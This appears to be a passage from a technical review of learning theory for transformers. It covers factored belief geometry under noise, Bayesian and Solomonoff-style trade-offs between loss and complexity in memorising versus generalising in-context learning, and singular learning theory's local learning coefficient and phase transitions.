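With conditionally independent parts, a preference for the factored encoding costs nothing. Noise can change that. In the two-part source, suppose that with probability 0.2 a random letter replaces the true one, and the observer sees an A. A genuine A has probability 0.8 × 1/16 = 0.05, and a random one has probability 0.2 × 1/4 = 0.05, so the two explanations are equally likely. If the A is genuine, both parts are now in P. If it is random, all four combinations are still equally likely. Averaging the two cases gives the exact belief:

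| | PP | PQ | QP | QQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact belief | 0.625 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Product of separate beliefs | 0.5625 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.0625 |

Each part on its own is in P with probability 0.75, and the second row is calculated from these separate probabilities. The two parts have become correlated, because finding one in Q would suggest that the letter was random and so told the observer less about the other. Separate beliefs cannot represent this correlation, so the second row halves the probability that both parts are in Q.

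Shai and colleagues added noise of this kind to the five-factor source at rates of up to 50%. At every rate, the networks first collapsed to about ten dimensions within hundreds of training steps. They stayed near ten at rates of up to 5%, but at 10% and above they slowly expanded into more dimensions as the loss fell further. Even at 50%, the spread of variance ended up closer to the factored prediction than to the joint one.

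The researchers conclude that transformers have an inductive bias towards factoring, meaning that they tend to favour factored solutions more than the data require. The researchers attribute this bias to the architecture and call the factored solution an attractor that training leaves only under sustained pressure from the loss.

The early collapse is weaker evidence than it looks. In the run without noise, the count fell below ten before settling at 11, so training seems to pass through a phase with very few dimensions anyway. A count near ten during that phase need not mean five separate beliefs. Variance is also an imperfect guide to information. Emneby and colleagues found beliefs in directions with almost no variance, so a network could store some correlations in the 5% of variance that the count excludes. Comparing the loss at the plateau with that of the best possible factored predictor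 would show whether the network was failing to use correlations at that point.

### Agents that respond to each other

*Beliefs in feedback* extends the theory to parts that influence each other in both directions. Each agent has a memory, receives the other's action as input and responds with an action of its own. As long as the tokens record both agents' actions, an observer's beliefs about the two memories stay separate. If both agents have three memory states and one has three possible actions, the joint encoding needs 26 dimensions and the factored one 10. (The observer must track one agent's next action together with its memory, so that agent counts as having nine states.)

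The paper also proves that any process with two streams of symbols can be written as two agents in such a loop. A factorisation therefore always exists, but it saves much only if the agents' memories are small. Many processes have more than one factorisation, and the paper does not settle which one a transformer tends to learn.

Its main test is a game of telephone, in which each of N agents passes its output to the next. The factored encoding needs 8N dimensions and the joint one needs 9ᴺ − 1. With five agents, that is 40 dimensions versus 59,048. For three, four and five agents, the trained networks needed the same number of directions to capture 95% of the variance as ideal factored beliefs would, give or take one. Ideal joint beliefs would have needed 19, 52 and 124 directions.

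The paper then removed one agent's actions from the training sequences of a different pair of agents. The agents are no longer conditionally independent given the remaining tokens, so an ideal predictor has to track about 22 dimensions instead of 8. The networks used 27 on average, compared with 16 when they saw everything, and hiding the actions increased the number in all ten comparisons. The theory correctly predicted this increase, but its prediction of the number was much less accurate here than in the game of telephone, because the networks that saw everything used twice as many dimensions as they needed.

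### The same picture from a different search

Kumar and colleagues are less optimistic about training. Their fractured entangled representation hypothesis is that training a network towards a fixed objective tends to split a single concept into redundant pieces (fracture) and let unrelated pieces interfere with each other (entanglement). Their evidence comes from the small skull-drawing networks described earlier, which are not transformers and do not predict sequences.

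The gradient-trained network started from random weights in an architecture that could represent the evolved solution exactly. The skull's left-right symmetry appeared only in its final layer, whereas in the evolved network it appeared early and persisted. Changing a single weight in the evolved network could widen the mouth or close one eye, but in the gradient-trained network it only distorted the picture. The contrast also held for images of a butterfly and an apple, and for activations viewed in rotated coordinates.

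Kumar and colleagues suspect that the order of discovery matters. The ancestors of the evolved skull were symmetric long before they looked like a skull, so later changes built on that symmetry. They do not blame gradient descent alone. In an earlier experiment, networks evolved to match fixed Picbreeder images had more neurons and connections than the originals. The important difference may be whether the search aims at a target or explores without one.

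This result is compatible with the five-factor experiments because "factored" means something different in each. Orthogonal subspaces separate a network's information about each part, but they don't show whether the network reuses one computation for several parts. The three Mess3 factors in the independent source had identical parameters, so a fully unified network could apply one update rule to all of them. A network with three redundant copies of that rule could have the same subspaces and pass the same tests.

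The skull example also bears on theories that rank solutions by simplicity. The evolved network generates the image with only 24 distinct neuron patterns, while the gradient-trained one uses far more. Ranking the networks by description length would presumably put the evolved one first, but gradient descent did not find it. However, Kumar and colleagues warn against equating a good representation with a short one, since the shortest description of a skull might have no separate control for the jaw.

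### A bias of training, or a change in the evidence?

Early factoring need not be a peculiarity of gradient descent. An ideal Bayesian learner that penalises complexity could also start with a factored solution and change its mind as data accumulate. Suppose the joint solution takes ΔC more bits to describe and saves ΔL bits of loss per token. After n tokens, the posterior odds in its favour are

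log₂(odds) = nΔL − ΔC

The factored solution is preferred until n reaches ΔC/ΔL. If the joint solution takes 100,000 more bits to describe and saves 0.001 bits per token, the switch comes after 100 million tokens. Shai and colleagues used 25,000 sequences of eight tokens in each training step, so the switch would come at step 500. With a saving of 0.1 bits per token, it would come at step 5.

This account also predicts how the result depends on noise. Without noise, the joint solution offers no saving, so the factored solution is always preferred. A little noise produces a small saving and a late switch to the joint solution, and more noise makes the switch happen earlier. The noisy-channel runs broadly followed this pattern.

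Training dynamics could also explain this pattern. Correlations between parts may improve predictions less than beliefs about each part separately, in which case they produce weaker gradients and gradient descent learns them later. Training would then plateau at a factored representation even if no posterior favoured it. The lack of weight decay removes one explicit preference for simple solutions, but the initial weights, the architecture and small-batch noise could still favour them.

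The noisy-channel runs cannot separate the two accounts if every training step uses fresh sequences, as is usual with synthetic sources, because the amount of data then grows with the number of steps. An experiment could separate them by fixing the number of distinct sequences and varying the number of steps. At each data size, researchers would start some networks from random weights and others from networks that had already expanded on noisier data, then train them all until both the loss and the geometry stopped changing.

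If the posterior explains early factoring, the final encoding should depend on the size of the data set and not on the encoding a network starts with. On small data sets, even the expanded networks should return to the factored encoding, and on large ones, both groups should end with the joint encoding. If training dynamics explain early factoring, networks should expand when trained for more steps on the same data, or keep different encodings depending on where they started.

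A network can also add dimensions to memorise a small data set, so the researchers would need to check on new sequences that the extra dimensions carry the predicted correlations. They would also need to intervene on those dimensions to test whether the network uses them, since it might keep unused ones if nothing in training removes them.

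## Weighing strategies by loss and program length

The formula log₂(odds) = nΔL − ΔC, used earlier to compare joint and factored encodings, requires a length in bits for each solution. Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, provides one by treating every hypothesis as a computer program.

### Shorter programs weigh more

Take a universal machine, meaning one that can run any program, and feed it random bits. The chance that the bits spell out a particular program of length ℓ is 2^−ℓ, so a 20-bit program is 1,024 times as likely as a 30-bit one. The algorithmic probability m(x) of an output x adds up these chances for all programs that produce it. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) is the length of the shortest such program:

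m(x) = Σ 2^−|p|, summed over every program p that outputs x

K(x) = the smallest |p| among those programs

K(x) equals −log₂ m(x) up to a constant. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it, while a sequence of a million coin flips almost always has a complexity close to a million bits.

Solomonoff's method predicts by averaging over all programs with these weights. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) derives the guarantee that makes such averages attractive. If a mixture gives a predictor weight w, the mixture's total loss on any sequence exceeds that predictor's loss by at most −log₂ w bits. A predictor with weight 2^−100 can therefore beat the mixture by at most 100 bits in total, even over a billion tokens.

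No algorithm can compute K(x) for every x. Confirming that a program is the shortest one that prints x requires ruling out all shorter programs, and no general procedure can tell which of those run forever. Any program that prints x gives an upper bound on K(x), but we usually can't confirm the exact value.

Solomonoff's predictions are not computable either. Sterkenburg presents a version of an argument by Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by computing its prediction at each step and writing down a bit to which it gave a probability of 1/2 or less. A program can generate this sequence, but the predictor loses at least one bit at every step. So no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence, and Solomonoff's mixture can do so only because it is not computable. Running more programs for longer raises the estimated probability of a sequence towards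 its true value. But a prediction is a ratio of two such probabilities, and the estimated ratio can move in either direction, so nobody can tell how close it is to the true value.

### Two ideal predictors for the same training data

A theory of transformers therefore needs a computable substitute. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, built one for in-context learning, in which a network uses earlier tokens in its prompt to predict later ones. They drew D tasks from a broad distribution and trained small transformers only on sequences generated from those tasks. A memorising predictor is Bayes-optimal for the D tasks, while a generalising predictor is Bayes-optimal for the distribution they came from.

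| Family | A task | Memorising predictor | Generalising predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balls and urns | An urn with its own mix of ball types | Averages the D training urns, giving more weight to those that explain the balls so far | Counts each type so far and adds one to each count |
| Linear regression | A vector w, with y = w·x + noise | Averages the D training vectors in the same way | Ridge regression on the examples in the prompt |
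| Classification | An item with one of two labels | Recalls the label of the training item most like the query | Copies the label of the prompt item most like the query |

(In classification, both predictors actually take a weighted average of labels, in which similar items count most.)

Suppose there are two training urns, one with 90% red balls and one with 20%, and the first three balls drawn are red. The memorising predictor then puts almost all its probability on the first urn and gives the next ball an 89% chance of being red. The generalising predictor gives it (3 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 80%. On a new urn that is half red, the generalising predictor's estimate approaches 50% as it sees more balls. The memorising predictor settles on the closer of its two urns and gives red a 20% chance.

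Wurgaft and colleagues varied D from 4 to 4,096 and compared the networks' outputs with both predictors throughout 100,000 training steps. They placed each network h on a scale from 0 (generalising) to 1 (memorising):

relative distance = ½ [1 + (d(h, G) − d(h, M)) / d(G, M)]

Here M and G are the two predictors, and d measures how much two sets of predictions differ. At the end of training, networks trained on few tasks behaved like M and those trained on many behaved like G, an effect known as the task-diversity threshold. At intermediate diversity, a network first approached G and later moved to M, which is known as transient generalisation. Earlier studies had found both effects in individual tasks, and Wurgaft and colleagues reproduced them in all three families.

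Optimal prediction alone explains neither effect. M has the lowest loss on the training tasks at any diversity, so a perfect learner with unlimited data would gain nothing by generalising.

### Deriving the log odds

Wurgaft and colleagues' proposed explanation is that M fits better than G but is more complex. By Bayes' rule, the log odds η of M over G are the evidence from the training data plus the log of the prior odds.

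A predictor's log probability for the data is the negative of its total loss. If ΔL is the average loss of G minus that of M on the training tasks, a learner that made full use of N samples would collect NΔL of evidence for M. Networks learn less from each sample than such a learner would, so Wurgaft and colleagues assume that a network's loss falls as a power law, L(N) ≈ L(∞) + A/N^α. Summing A/n^α over N updates gives a total proportional to N^(1−α), and they use γN^(1−α) as the effective number of samples.

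This step is loose because the sum measures how much excess loss remains at each update rather than how much the update removes. A network whose loss falls faster is therefore treated as collecting evidence more slowly. It is safer to treat γN^(1−α) as a formula for diminishing returns, justified only if it fits the results.

For the prior, they modify Solomonoff's weights. A predictor Q gets a prior probability proportional to 2^−K(Q)^β, where the exponent β translates program length into difficulty for a transformer. The log odds become

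η = γN^(1−α)ΔL − ΔK^β

where ΔK^β stands for ln 2 × (K(M)^β − K(G)^β), a difference between two powers. With α = 0 and β = γ = 1, this is the ideal formula used for the joint and factored encodings, except that it uses natural logarithms. The fitted values of these parameters show how far the networks depart from that ideal.

Since K is not computable, Wurgaft and colleagues estimated it with file compressors. For each predictor, they took the Python code that implements it and any numbers it must store, such as the table of training urns. They stripped the comments from the code and replaced the stored numbers with the differences between successive entries. Then they compressed the code and numbers together with each of four standard compressors and took the size of the smallest file as an upper bound on K. The file for M grows with D because the table does, while the file for G stays the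 same size.

The prior odds depend heavily on the exponent β. If M takes 100,000 bits and G takes 10,000, Solomonoff's prior would favour G by 2^90,000 to 1, which no realistic amount of training could overcome. With β = 0.3, the odds in favour of G are about 56,000 to 1.

The posterior probability of M is σ(η) = 1/(1 + e^−η). The model's prediction for the next token is then a weighted average:

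prediction = σ(η) × M's prediction + (1 − σ(η)) × G's prediction

This makes the model Bayesian at two levels. M and G each update on the prompt, and training updates the weights given to M and G.

### When memorisation takes over

The two predictors have equal weight when η = 0, which happens at

N* = (ΔK^β / (γΔL))^(1/(1−α))

If α = 0.5, γ = 1, ΔK^β = 20 and ΔL = 0.02, the ratio is 1,000 and the exponent is 2, so N* is one million. The table shows what happens as N approaches this value.

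| N | η | Weight on the memorising predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | −18 | almost 0% |
| 640,000 | −4 | 2% |
| 810,000 | −2 | 12% |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 50% |
| 1,210,000 | 2 | 88% |
| 1,440,000 | 4 | 98% |

With α = 0, the crossover would come at N = 1,000. Diminishing returns delay it by a factor of 1,000 and also magnify the effect of other changes. Halving ΔL from 0.02 to 0.01 doubles the ratio and so quadruples N* to four million.

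Adding tasks delays the crossover in two ways. It lengthens M's table, which raises ΔK^β, and it makes the training tasks cover the distribution more densely, which brings the predictions of M and G closer together and lowers ΔL. If ΔK^β rises by half while ΔL halves, N* becomes nine times as large. On this account, the task-diversity threshold is the diversity at which N* equals the length of the training run, so longer training should raise the threshold. If M and G became indistinguishable on the training data, N* would grow without limit and the network would keep generalising however long it trained.

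### How well the formula fits

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on 72 maps, each covering 11 training runs with different numbers of tasks. The maps differed in prompt length, task dimension and MLP width. For each map, they fitted α, β and γ to the transformers' outputs on 80% of the combinations of N and D and held back the other 20%.

| Family | Match with the transformer's predictions | Correlation of the posterior with relative distance |
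|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | R² = 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Classification | agreement = 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Balls and urns | rank correlation = 0.97 | 0.99 |

The second column of results, the correlation with relative distance, is more informative than the first. When there are many tasks, M and G give similar predictions, so almost any average of the two matches the transformer's outputs. The correlation tests whether the formula puts the network at the right point between M and G, and the fitting did not use that measure. The formula also has only three parameters per map, while an earlier method that fits a separate weight for every combination of N and D would need over 900 for many of these maps. However, the held-back combinations came from the same grids as the fitted ones, so predicting them was largely interpolation.

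The formula also predicts that the move towards M will follow an S-shaped curve when plotted against N^(1−α), and that behaviour will change fastest near the crossover. Both predictions held in the urn task. The crossover time should also grow faster than in proportion to D, and it did. To observe late crossovers, the researchers trained one network on 256 urns for 2 million steps and another on 512 urns for 10 million, lowering the learning rate during training. The last two crossovers they observed deviated from the prediction because the networks moved towards memorisation more slowly than the formula implies.

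Wurgaft and colleagues say one of these results refutes a claim by Raventós and colleagues, who made the task-diversity threshold widely known. The claim was that above this threshold a transformer only gets closer to G, however long it trains. In Wurgaft and colleagues' regression networks with 256 and 512 tasks, the distance to M fell faster than the distance to G, so the relative distance moved towards M. But the distance to G was also still falling after 100,000 steps, so it is an extrapolation to say that these networks would eventually move away from G.

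### What the formula takes from training

The formula needs a network's outputs, though not its weights, because its three parameters are fitted to those outputs. So nobody could have calculated the crossover time of a new architecture from the data and the compressed files alone. Removing any of the parameters made the fit worse. Without β, the penalty on complexity was much too sharp, and without α, memorisation came much too early.

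β also depends on the network. It fell exponentially as the researchers widened the MLP, and wider networks memorised more. The training tasks, the two predictors and their compressed sizes don't depend on the width, so the ideal part of the theory can't explain the change. Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that larger models may penalise complexity less.

File size is also a poor measure of how hard a program is for a transformer to learn. In three of the classification conditions, M and G had similar losses and their Python code compressed to about the same size when there were few items. The formula therefore favoured neither strongly, but the transformers were very close to M. Wurgaft and colleagues got a good fit only after multiplying the code size of G by five in those three conditions. Storing a few labels was apparently much easier for a transformer than learning to copy one from the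 prompt.

The learning rate also matters. Under the formula, M's weight should eventually approach 1 whenever M has the lower loss, but many networks trained at a constant learning rate levelled off earlier. Gradually lowering the rate brought some of them closer to the predicted curve. In linear regression, this effect appeared when the rate took 500 steps to rise to its maximum at the start of training, but largely disappeared when the rise took 5,000 steps. The two predictors' losses and program lengths do not explain this difference.

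The researchers also supplied the two candidates, M and G, in advance. The formula ranks them but would not have produced either, and it cannot describe a network that does something else. An untrained network starts with η well below zero, so the formula would classify it as an almost perfect generaliser. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore apply the formula only once the network's outputs are close to a mixture of M and G. They expect it to extend to a task with Markov chains, where other researchers have found four predictors, but they have not tested this.

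Finally, matching a network's outputs does not identify its mechanism. The network could contain separate circuits for M and G and blend their results, or it could have a single mechanism whose outputs lie between those of M and G. The urn networks had one layer and never developed the copying circuit that mechanistic accounts use to explain transience in classification, yet their generalisation was still transient. The trade-off between loss and complexity may therefore be more general than any one circuit that produces it.

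### Recovering the beliefs a transformer has absorbed

As with belief states, two beliefs about a task can agree on the next token and differ only on later ones. For example, one observer may be certain that an urn is half red and half blue, while another thinks it is equally likely to be all red or all blue. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) use this fact in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* to recover a transformer's implicit beliefs about the task.

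In their method, predictive Monte Carlo, the researchers give the transformer an empty prompt, then repeatedly sample a token from its prediction and append it. After a long run, they calculate which task best fits the sequence. For an urn, this is the proportion of each ball type. The resulting task is one sample from the network's implicit prior over tasks, and many runs approximate the whole prior. Starting from a prompt with some observations gives the posterior instead. The first observer above would produce sequences that are each about half red, and the second would produce sequences of a single colour.

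Aswadi and colleagues first tried this on a transformer trained on coins whose chance of heads was drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. The recovered prior was close to uniform, and after a prompt with 5 heads and 27 tails, the samples closely followed the exact posterior. They then applied the method to balls and urns, linear regression and Markov chains. With only a few training tasks, the recovered priors clustered near those tasks. With more tasks, the posteriors moved from the memorising answer to the generalising one. At intermediate diversity, they approached the generalising answer during training and then returned to the memorising one. The task-diversity threshold and transient generalisation therefore appear in the networks' implicit beliefs as well as in their predictions. In the urn task, with prompts of 16 balls, the threshold was visible in the posteriors but not in the comparison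 of predictions.

In a regression network trained on eight tasks, a prompt from an unfamiliar task produced a posterior that matched neither the memorising nor the generalising predictor. This may be the network's actual posterior, or the method may have failed; Aswadi and colleagues could not determine which. The method assumes that the network generates sequences in which the order of observations does not matter, at least in the long run (a weaker version of this assumption is enough for Markov chains). Training on data with this property encourages the network's sequences to have it too, but does not guarantee it.

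The recovered prior is a distribution over tasks, so it does not directly test the prior over strategies, 2^−K(Q)^β, but it could test how a network combines M and G. In Wurgaft and colleagues' model, the weights on M and G stay fixed while the network reads a prompt. A fully Bayesian learner would also update these weights during the prompt, shifting towards G when the balls did not match any training urn.

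Sampling from an empty prompt could show whether the learner is fully Bayesian or combines M and G with fixed weights. If it is fully Bayesian and gives M a weight of 30%, about 30% of long sequences should settle on a training urn, and the rest on proportions from across the whole distribution. With fixed weights, G would follow the proportions so far while M kept pulling them towards a training urn, so nearly every sequence should eventually drift to a training urn. The difference also matters for unfamiliar tasks, because Wurgaft and colleagues fitted their formula only to sequences from the training tasks.

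### Is deep learning a search for programs?

Some researchers who study network internals favour a broader hypothesis, that deep learning works because it is a tractable form of program synthesis. Training would then be a search for simple algorithms, built from reusable parts, that explain the data. Gradient descent might arrive at solutions similar to those of Solomonoff's method, though it does not list and test programs as that method does. Supporters point to networks that first memorise examples of modular addition and later develop a compact algorithm for it. They also cite the image classifier InceptionV1, in which a car detector combines detectors in earlier layers for wheels, windows and car bodies, and many detectors share the same edge detectors.

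The work on in-context strategies supports a limited version of this hypothesis. Program length helps predict which strategy a network follows, but only after an exponent weakens its influence and, in three conditions, a factor of five corrects it. The skull-drawing networks are evidence against a stronger version, because gradient descent did not find a much more compact solution that the architecture could represent.

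Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, object that next-token loss rewards matching the probabilities in the training data and does not weight programs by length. They tested 26 versions of language models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, on streams of digits from a fixed class of small programs, and compared them with a simple code that predicts each digit from the frequencies so far. By the guarantee for mixtures, a mixture that gave this code a weight of 0.10 would have a total loss at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits higher than the code's.

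After 24 symbols, the best model was 4.5 bits behind the limit, the median model 36.5 and the worst 128. Over 256 symbols, the gap levelled off at 7 to 13 bits for the three models closest to the limit, but kept growing for other models. A gap that levels off at 7 to 13 bits would fit a mixture that gave the code a weight between about 1/128 and 1/8,000.

These results count against the claim that language models approximate Solomonoff's predictions within a prompt. They count less against program synthesis, which concerns what training builds into the weights. A network could learn compact algorithms for language and arithmetic and still be poor at inferring an unfamiliar digit program from 24 symbols. Zenil and colleagues accept that a language model may learn algorithmic regularities or carry out bounded, program-like procedures, but they deny that training on next-token loss amounts to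 Solomonoff induction.

Sterkenburg raises a more basic doubt about whether Solomonoff induction is an ideal worth approximating. It is not computable, but defenders reply that one can at least approximate it. However, a user has to stop the approximation at some point to make a prediction. If a computable rule decides when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument defeats it.

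Program length also depends on the choice of machine. By the invariance theorem, changing the machine changes K by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that lets one machine simulate the other. For two fixed machines, this constant becomes negligible as the data grow, but for a particular object, a suitable choice of machine can make the difference arbitrarily large. The comparison between M and G concerns two particular programs, so it is sensitive to this choice. Measuring them in compressed Python is a choice of machine, and the factor of five shows how much such a choice can matter.

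Sterkenburg also questions whether the method succeeds because it favours simplicity. The same class of predictors has other mathematical descriptions in which short programs play no special role. The predictors are guaranteed to succeed because they give every computable hypothesis some weight, and a prior that did not favour short programs could do that too.

A preference for simple hypotheses can arise without a penalty on length. Compare a fair coin with a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A particular sequence of 5 heads and 5 tails has probability 1/1,024 under the fair-coin hypothesis and 1/2,772 under the flexible one, so the evidence favours the fair coin by 2.7 to 1. The flexible hypothesis does worse because it spreads its probability over many sequences that did not occur. With 9 heads and 1 tail, the evidence favours the flexible hypothesis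 by 9.3 to 1.

Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, found this behaviour in transformers trained on two kinds of Markov chain, in which the next symbol depended on either the last symbol or the last three. The second kind includes the first as a special case, but the trained networks used only the last symbol on sequences of the first kind and all three on sequences of the second. The two kinds were equally common in training, so this behaviour does not require a bias towards short programs. Deora and colleagues explain it by the same balance of fit and flexibility as in the coin example. The networks show this preference within a prompt, after training has fixed their weights, so it does not show that training itself favours simple strategies.

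These philosophical objections are about whether a preference for short programs is justified. To predict what transformers learn, it is enough that training has this preference, justified or not. Wurgaft and colleagues assume the preference as a constraint and then test it. But a theory of transformers defended this way cannot rely on Solomonoff's guarantees. Its prior has to be accurate for the network in question, and Wurgaft and colleagues suggest improving the prior by replacing file size with a measure of how many parameters a network effectively uses to implement each solution.

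## Weighing solutions by how tightly they fix the weights

A transformer can usually implement the same solution with many different weight settings. If the ideal learner has a prior over weight settings instead of programs, a solution's posterior probability is the total over every setting that implements it or comes close. That probability therefore depends on the volume of weight space around the solution as well as its loss. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory describes how this volume affects the posterior. Its measure of complexity is the local learning coefficient (LLC). *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) describes the LLC as an effective parameter count, the kind of measure Wurgaft and colleagues proposed.

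### How volume shrinks

The two-weight network that learns to multiply by six shows what the LLC measures. Its loss is zero along the curve w₁w₂ = 6, and the settings with a loss below a small tolerance ε form a strip along this curve. The strip's width is proportional to √ε because the loss grows with the square of the distance from the curve, so halving the tolerance shrinks the strip's area to about 71% of what it was. A loss of w₁² + w₂² is zero only at the origin. The settings below the tolerance form a disc whose area is proportional to ε, so halving the tolerance halves the area.

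In general, if V(ε) is the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the solution's, then for small ε

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

and the exponent λ is the LLC. It is 1/2 for the strip and 1 for the disc. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, introduced the measure and interpret it as the number of extra bits it takes to halve an already small error.

Each independent direction in which the loss rises quadratically adds 1/2 to the LLC, so a model with d parameters and one isolated best setting usually has an LLC of d/2. Directions that leave the loss unchanged add nothing. Neural networks have many such directions, which makes them "singular" in the theory's sense and keeps their LLCs below d/2. Unusually flat directions lower the LLC further. For example, the loss w₁²w₂⁴ has an LLC of 1/4 at the origin.

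Different solutions can have the same LLC. It is 1/2 everywhere on the curve w₁w₂ = 6, although the Gaussian prior and the curvature of the loss both favour equal weights. Lau and colleagues prove that smooth, reversible changes of coordinates leave the LLC unchanged. They wanted this property so that superficial differences between two descriptions of the same model would not affect its complexity.

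### From volume to posterior odds

Let L be a solution's average loss, in nats, on n training examples. Bayes' rule gives each weight setting a posterior density proportional to its prior density times e^(−n × loss). Settings whose loss exceeds L by much more than 1/n therefore contribute almost nothing. What matters is the volume of settings within about 1/n of L, and this is proportional to n^(−λ). The posterior probability of the region around the solution is then roughly proportional to e^(−nL) × n^(−λ). The negative logarithm of this quantity is the free energy:

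F ≈ nL + λ log n

The exact theorem, given in *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), also has a term in log log n and a remainder that stays bounded as n grows. That remainder includes the effect of the prior density.

Subtracting the free energies of two solutions A and B gives

log(odds of A over B) = n(L_B − L_A) + (λ_B − λ_A) log n

In the earlier formula, nΔL − ΔC, the complexity penalty was fixed. Here it grows with log n, because more data require specifying the weights more precisely.

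If the two solutions have equal loss, only the second term remains. With an LLC gap of 2 and n = 10,000, the odds in favour of the simpler solution are 10,000², or 10⁸ to 1. More data would raise these odds further. Each solution is a region of weight settings, most of which predict slightly worse than the best one, and additional data rule out a larger share of the region with the higher LLC. Ambiguous sentences left the odds unchanged in the example of the two grammatical rules because each hypothesis there was a single predictor.

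When the more complex solution also has the lower loss, the two terms favour different solutions. If the loss gap is 0.01 nats per example and the LLC gap is 20, the complex solution's loss term is lower by 0.01n and its complexity term is higher by 20 log n, so it has the lower total once n passes about 19,800.

| n | Gain from lower loss | Penalty for complexity | Posterior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
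| 10,000 | 100 | 184.2 | over 10³⁶ to 1 for the simple solution |
| 19,000 | 190 | 197.0 | 1,100 to 1 for the simple solution |
| 20,000 | 200 | 198.1 | 7 to 1 for the complex solution |
| 21,000 | 210 | 199.0 | 57,000 to 1 for the complex solution |

Almost all the probability moves from one solution to the other while n grows by about a tenth. Researchers call such a jump a Bayesian phase transition. They call the principle behind it internal model selection because the posterior selects between regions of a single network's weight space.

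The LLC also governs how well a Bayesian learner generalises. If the network can represent the data source exactly, the learner's expected excess loss is about λ/n, but only on new data from the same source.

### Estimating the LLC of a trained network

Measuring the volume around a large network directly is not feasible, so Lau and colleagues estimate the LLC by sampling. Starting from the trained weights w*, they repeatedly take a small gradient step, add random noise and pull the weights slightly back towards w*. The estimate is

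λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of the sampled weights − loss at w*)

where β sets how strongly the loss confines the sampling. The theory recommends β = 1/log n. In the two-weight network, the average excess loss is about 1/(2nβ), so the formula correctly gives 1/2. If a network has many redundant weights, much of the noise has no effect on the loss, and the estimate is low.

The result depends on how the sampling is set up. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) explains that the pull towards the solution w* must be weak enough for the samples to cover its whole basin but strong enough to keep them out of neighbouring basins. The sampling can also take a long time to settle. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) cites this as a reason to use a different estimate of local volume, which needs only a few samples.

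Carroll and colleagues ran into several of these problems. Some of their sampling runs diverged, so they searched for step sizes that gave stable estimates. For each estimate, they then used eight runs of 4,000 steps and discarded the first 2,500 steps of each run. Most runs still failed a standard convergence test. They discounted this result because the loss had drifted by less than 2% in 22 of the 25 cases they checked. The exceptions included fully trained networks with few training tasks, whose LLCs are part of the paper's main evidence.

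Another problem is that training may not have reached a minimum. At a saddle point, the loss falls in some directions, so the volume of settings with a loss below that of the saddle plus ε does not shrink to zero as ε does. The usual definition then fails, although the estimator still returns a number. Training often slows down near saddle points, and Levine lists finding the right measure for them as an open problem.

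The training procedure also affects the LLC. Lau and colleagues trained an image classifier, ResNet18, with different learning rates, batch sizes and amounts of momentum (a method that carries over part of the previous step). Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum led to lower LLCs and better test accuracy, even though most runs reached a training loss near zero. The posterior for a fixed prior and data set is the same in all these runs, so it cannot explain the differences between them.

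### From pentagon to hexagon

In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023), Chen, Lau and colleagues tested the theory on a network small enough for them to calculate LLCs exactly. The network, which is not a transformer, compresses six inputs into two hidden values and then tries to reconstruct the inputs. Only one input is non-zero at a time. The weights give each input a direction in the two-dimensional hidden space, and in many solutions these directions form a regular polygon. A pentagon stores five inputs and drops the sixth, while a hexagon stores all six.

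| Solution | LLC | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 7 | 0.06874 |
| Pentagon with a constant guess for the sixth input | 8.5 | 0.06180 |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 0.04819 |

The hexagon fixes three parameters that the pentagon leaves free, two for the sixth direction and one for the constant added to the sixth output. Each adds 1/2 to the LLC, which accounts for the gap of 1.5. The pentagon with a constant guess has the same LLC as the hexagon but a higher loss, so it never has the lowest free energy when only the two main terms are counted.

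Chen and colleagues sampled from the posterior at different values of n and found the main transition that the theory predicts. They then trained the network by gradient descent on random batches and saw the same polygons. The loss stayed level for long periods and then dropped suddenly, and the estimated LLC jumped with each drop. They call this pattern "opposing staircases". Their Bayesian antecedent hypothesis is that a Bayesian phase transition underlies each such transition in training.

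The staircases alone are weak evidence for this hypothesis. The Bayesian transitions happen as the number of examples grows, but the training transitions happen as the number of steps grows. Linear networks also tend to move from simple, inaccurate solutions to complex, accurate ones, and researchers have explained this from the equations of gradient descent without using a posterior. These networks learn the strongest patterns in the data fastest.

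In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) extended the theory to agents that learn from rewards. They trained an agent to find cheese on a grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of the episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. The agent first moved up and left with equal probability, then learned to head for the top-left region, and finally went straight to the cheese. Its estimated LLC rose sharply at each transition. Elliott and colleagues regard the theory as verified for Bayesian learning in small models, but describe its connection to training by gradient descent as a conjecture.

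### Ridge regression that gives way to memorised tasks

Carroll and colleagues applied the theory to transient generalisation in transformers. They used the linear regression task, in which the generalising predictor is ridge regression. Their main network had two layers and 2.65 million weights. They trained it for 150,000 steps on different numbers of tasks, from 1 to 32,768, and on an unlimited supply.

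With up to 128 tasks, the network ended close to the memorising predictor, and with 362 or more it ended close to ridge regression. With 16 to 128 tasks, it first approached ridge regression and then moved away. The loss on new tasks was lowest at step 2,570 with 16 tasks and at step 14,700 with 128.

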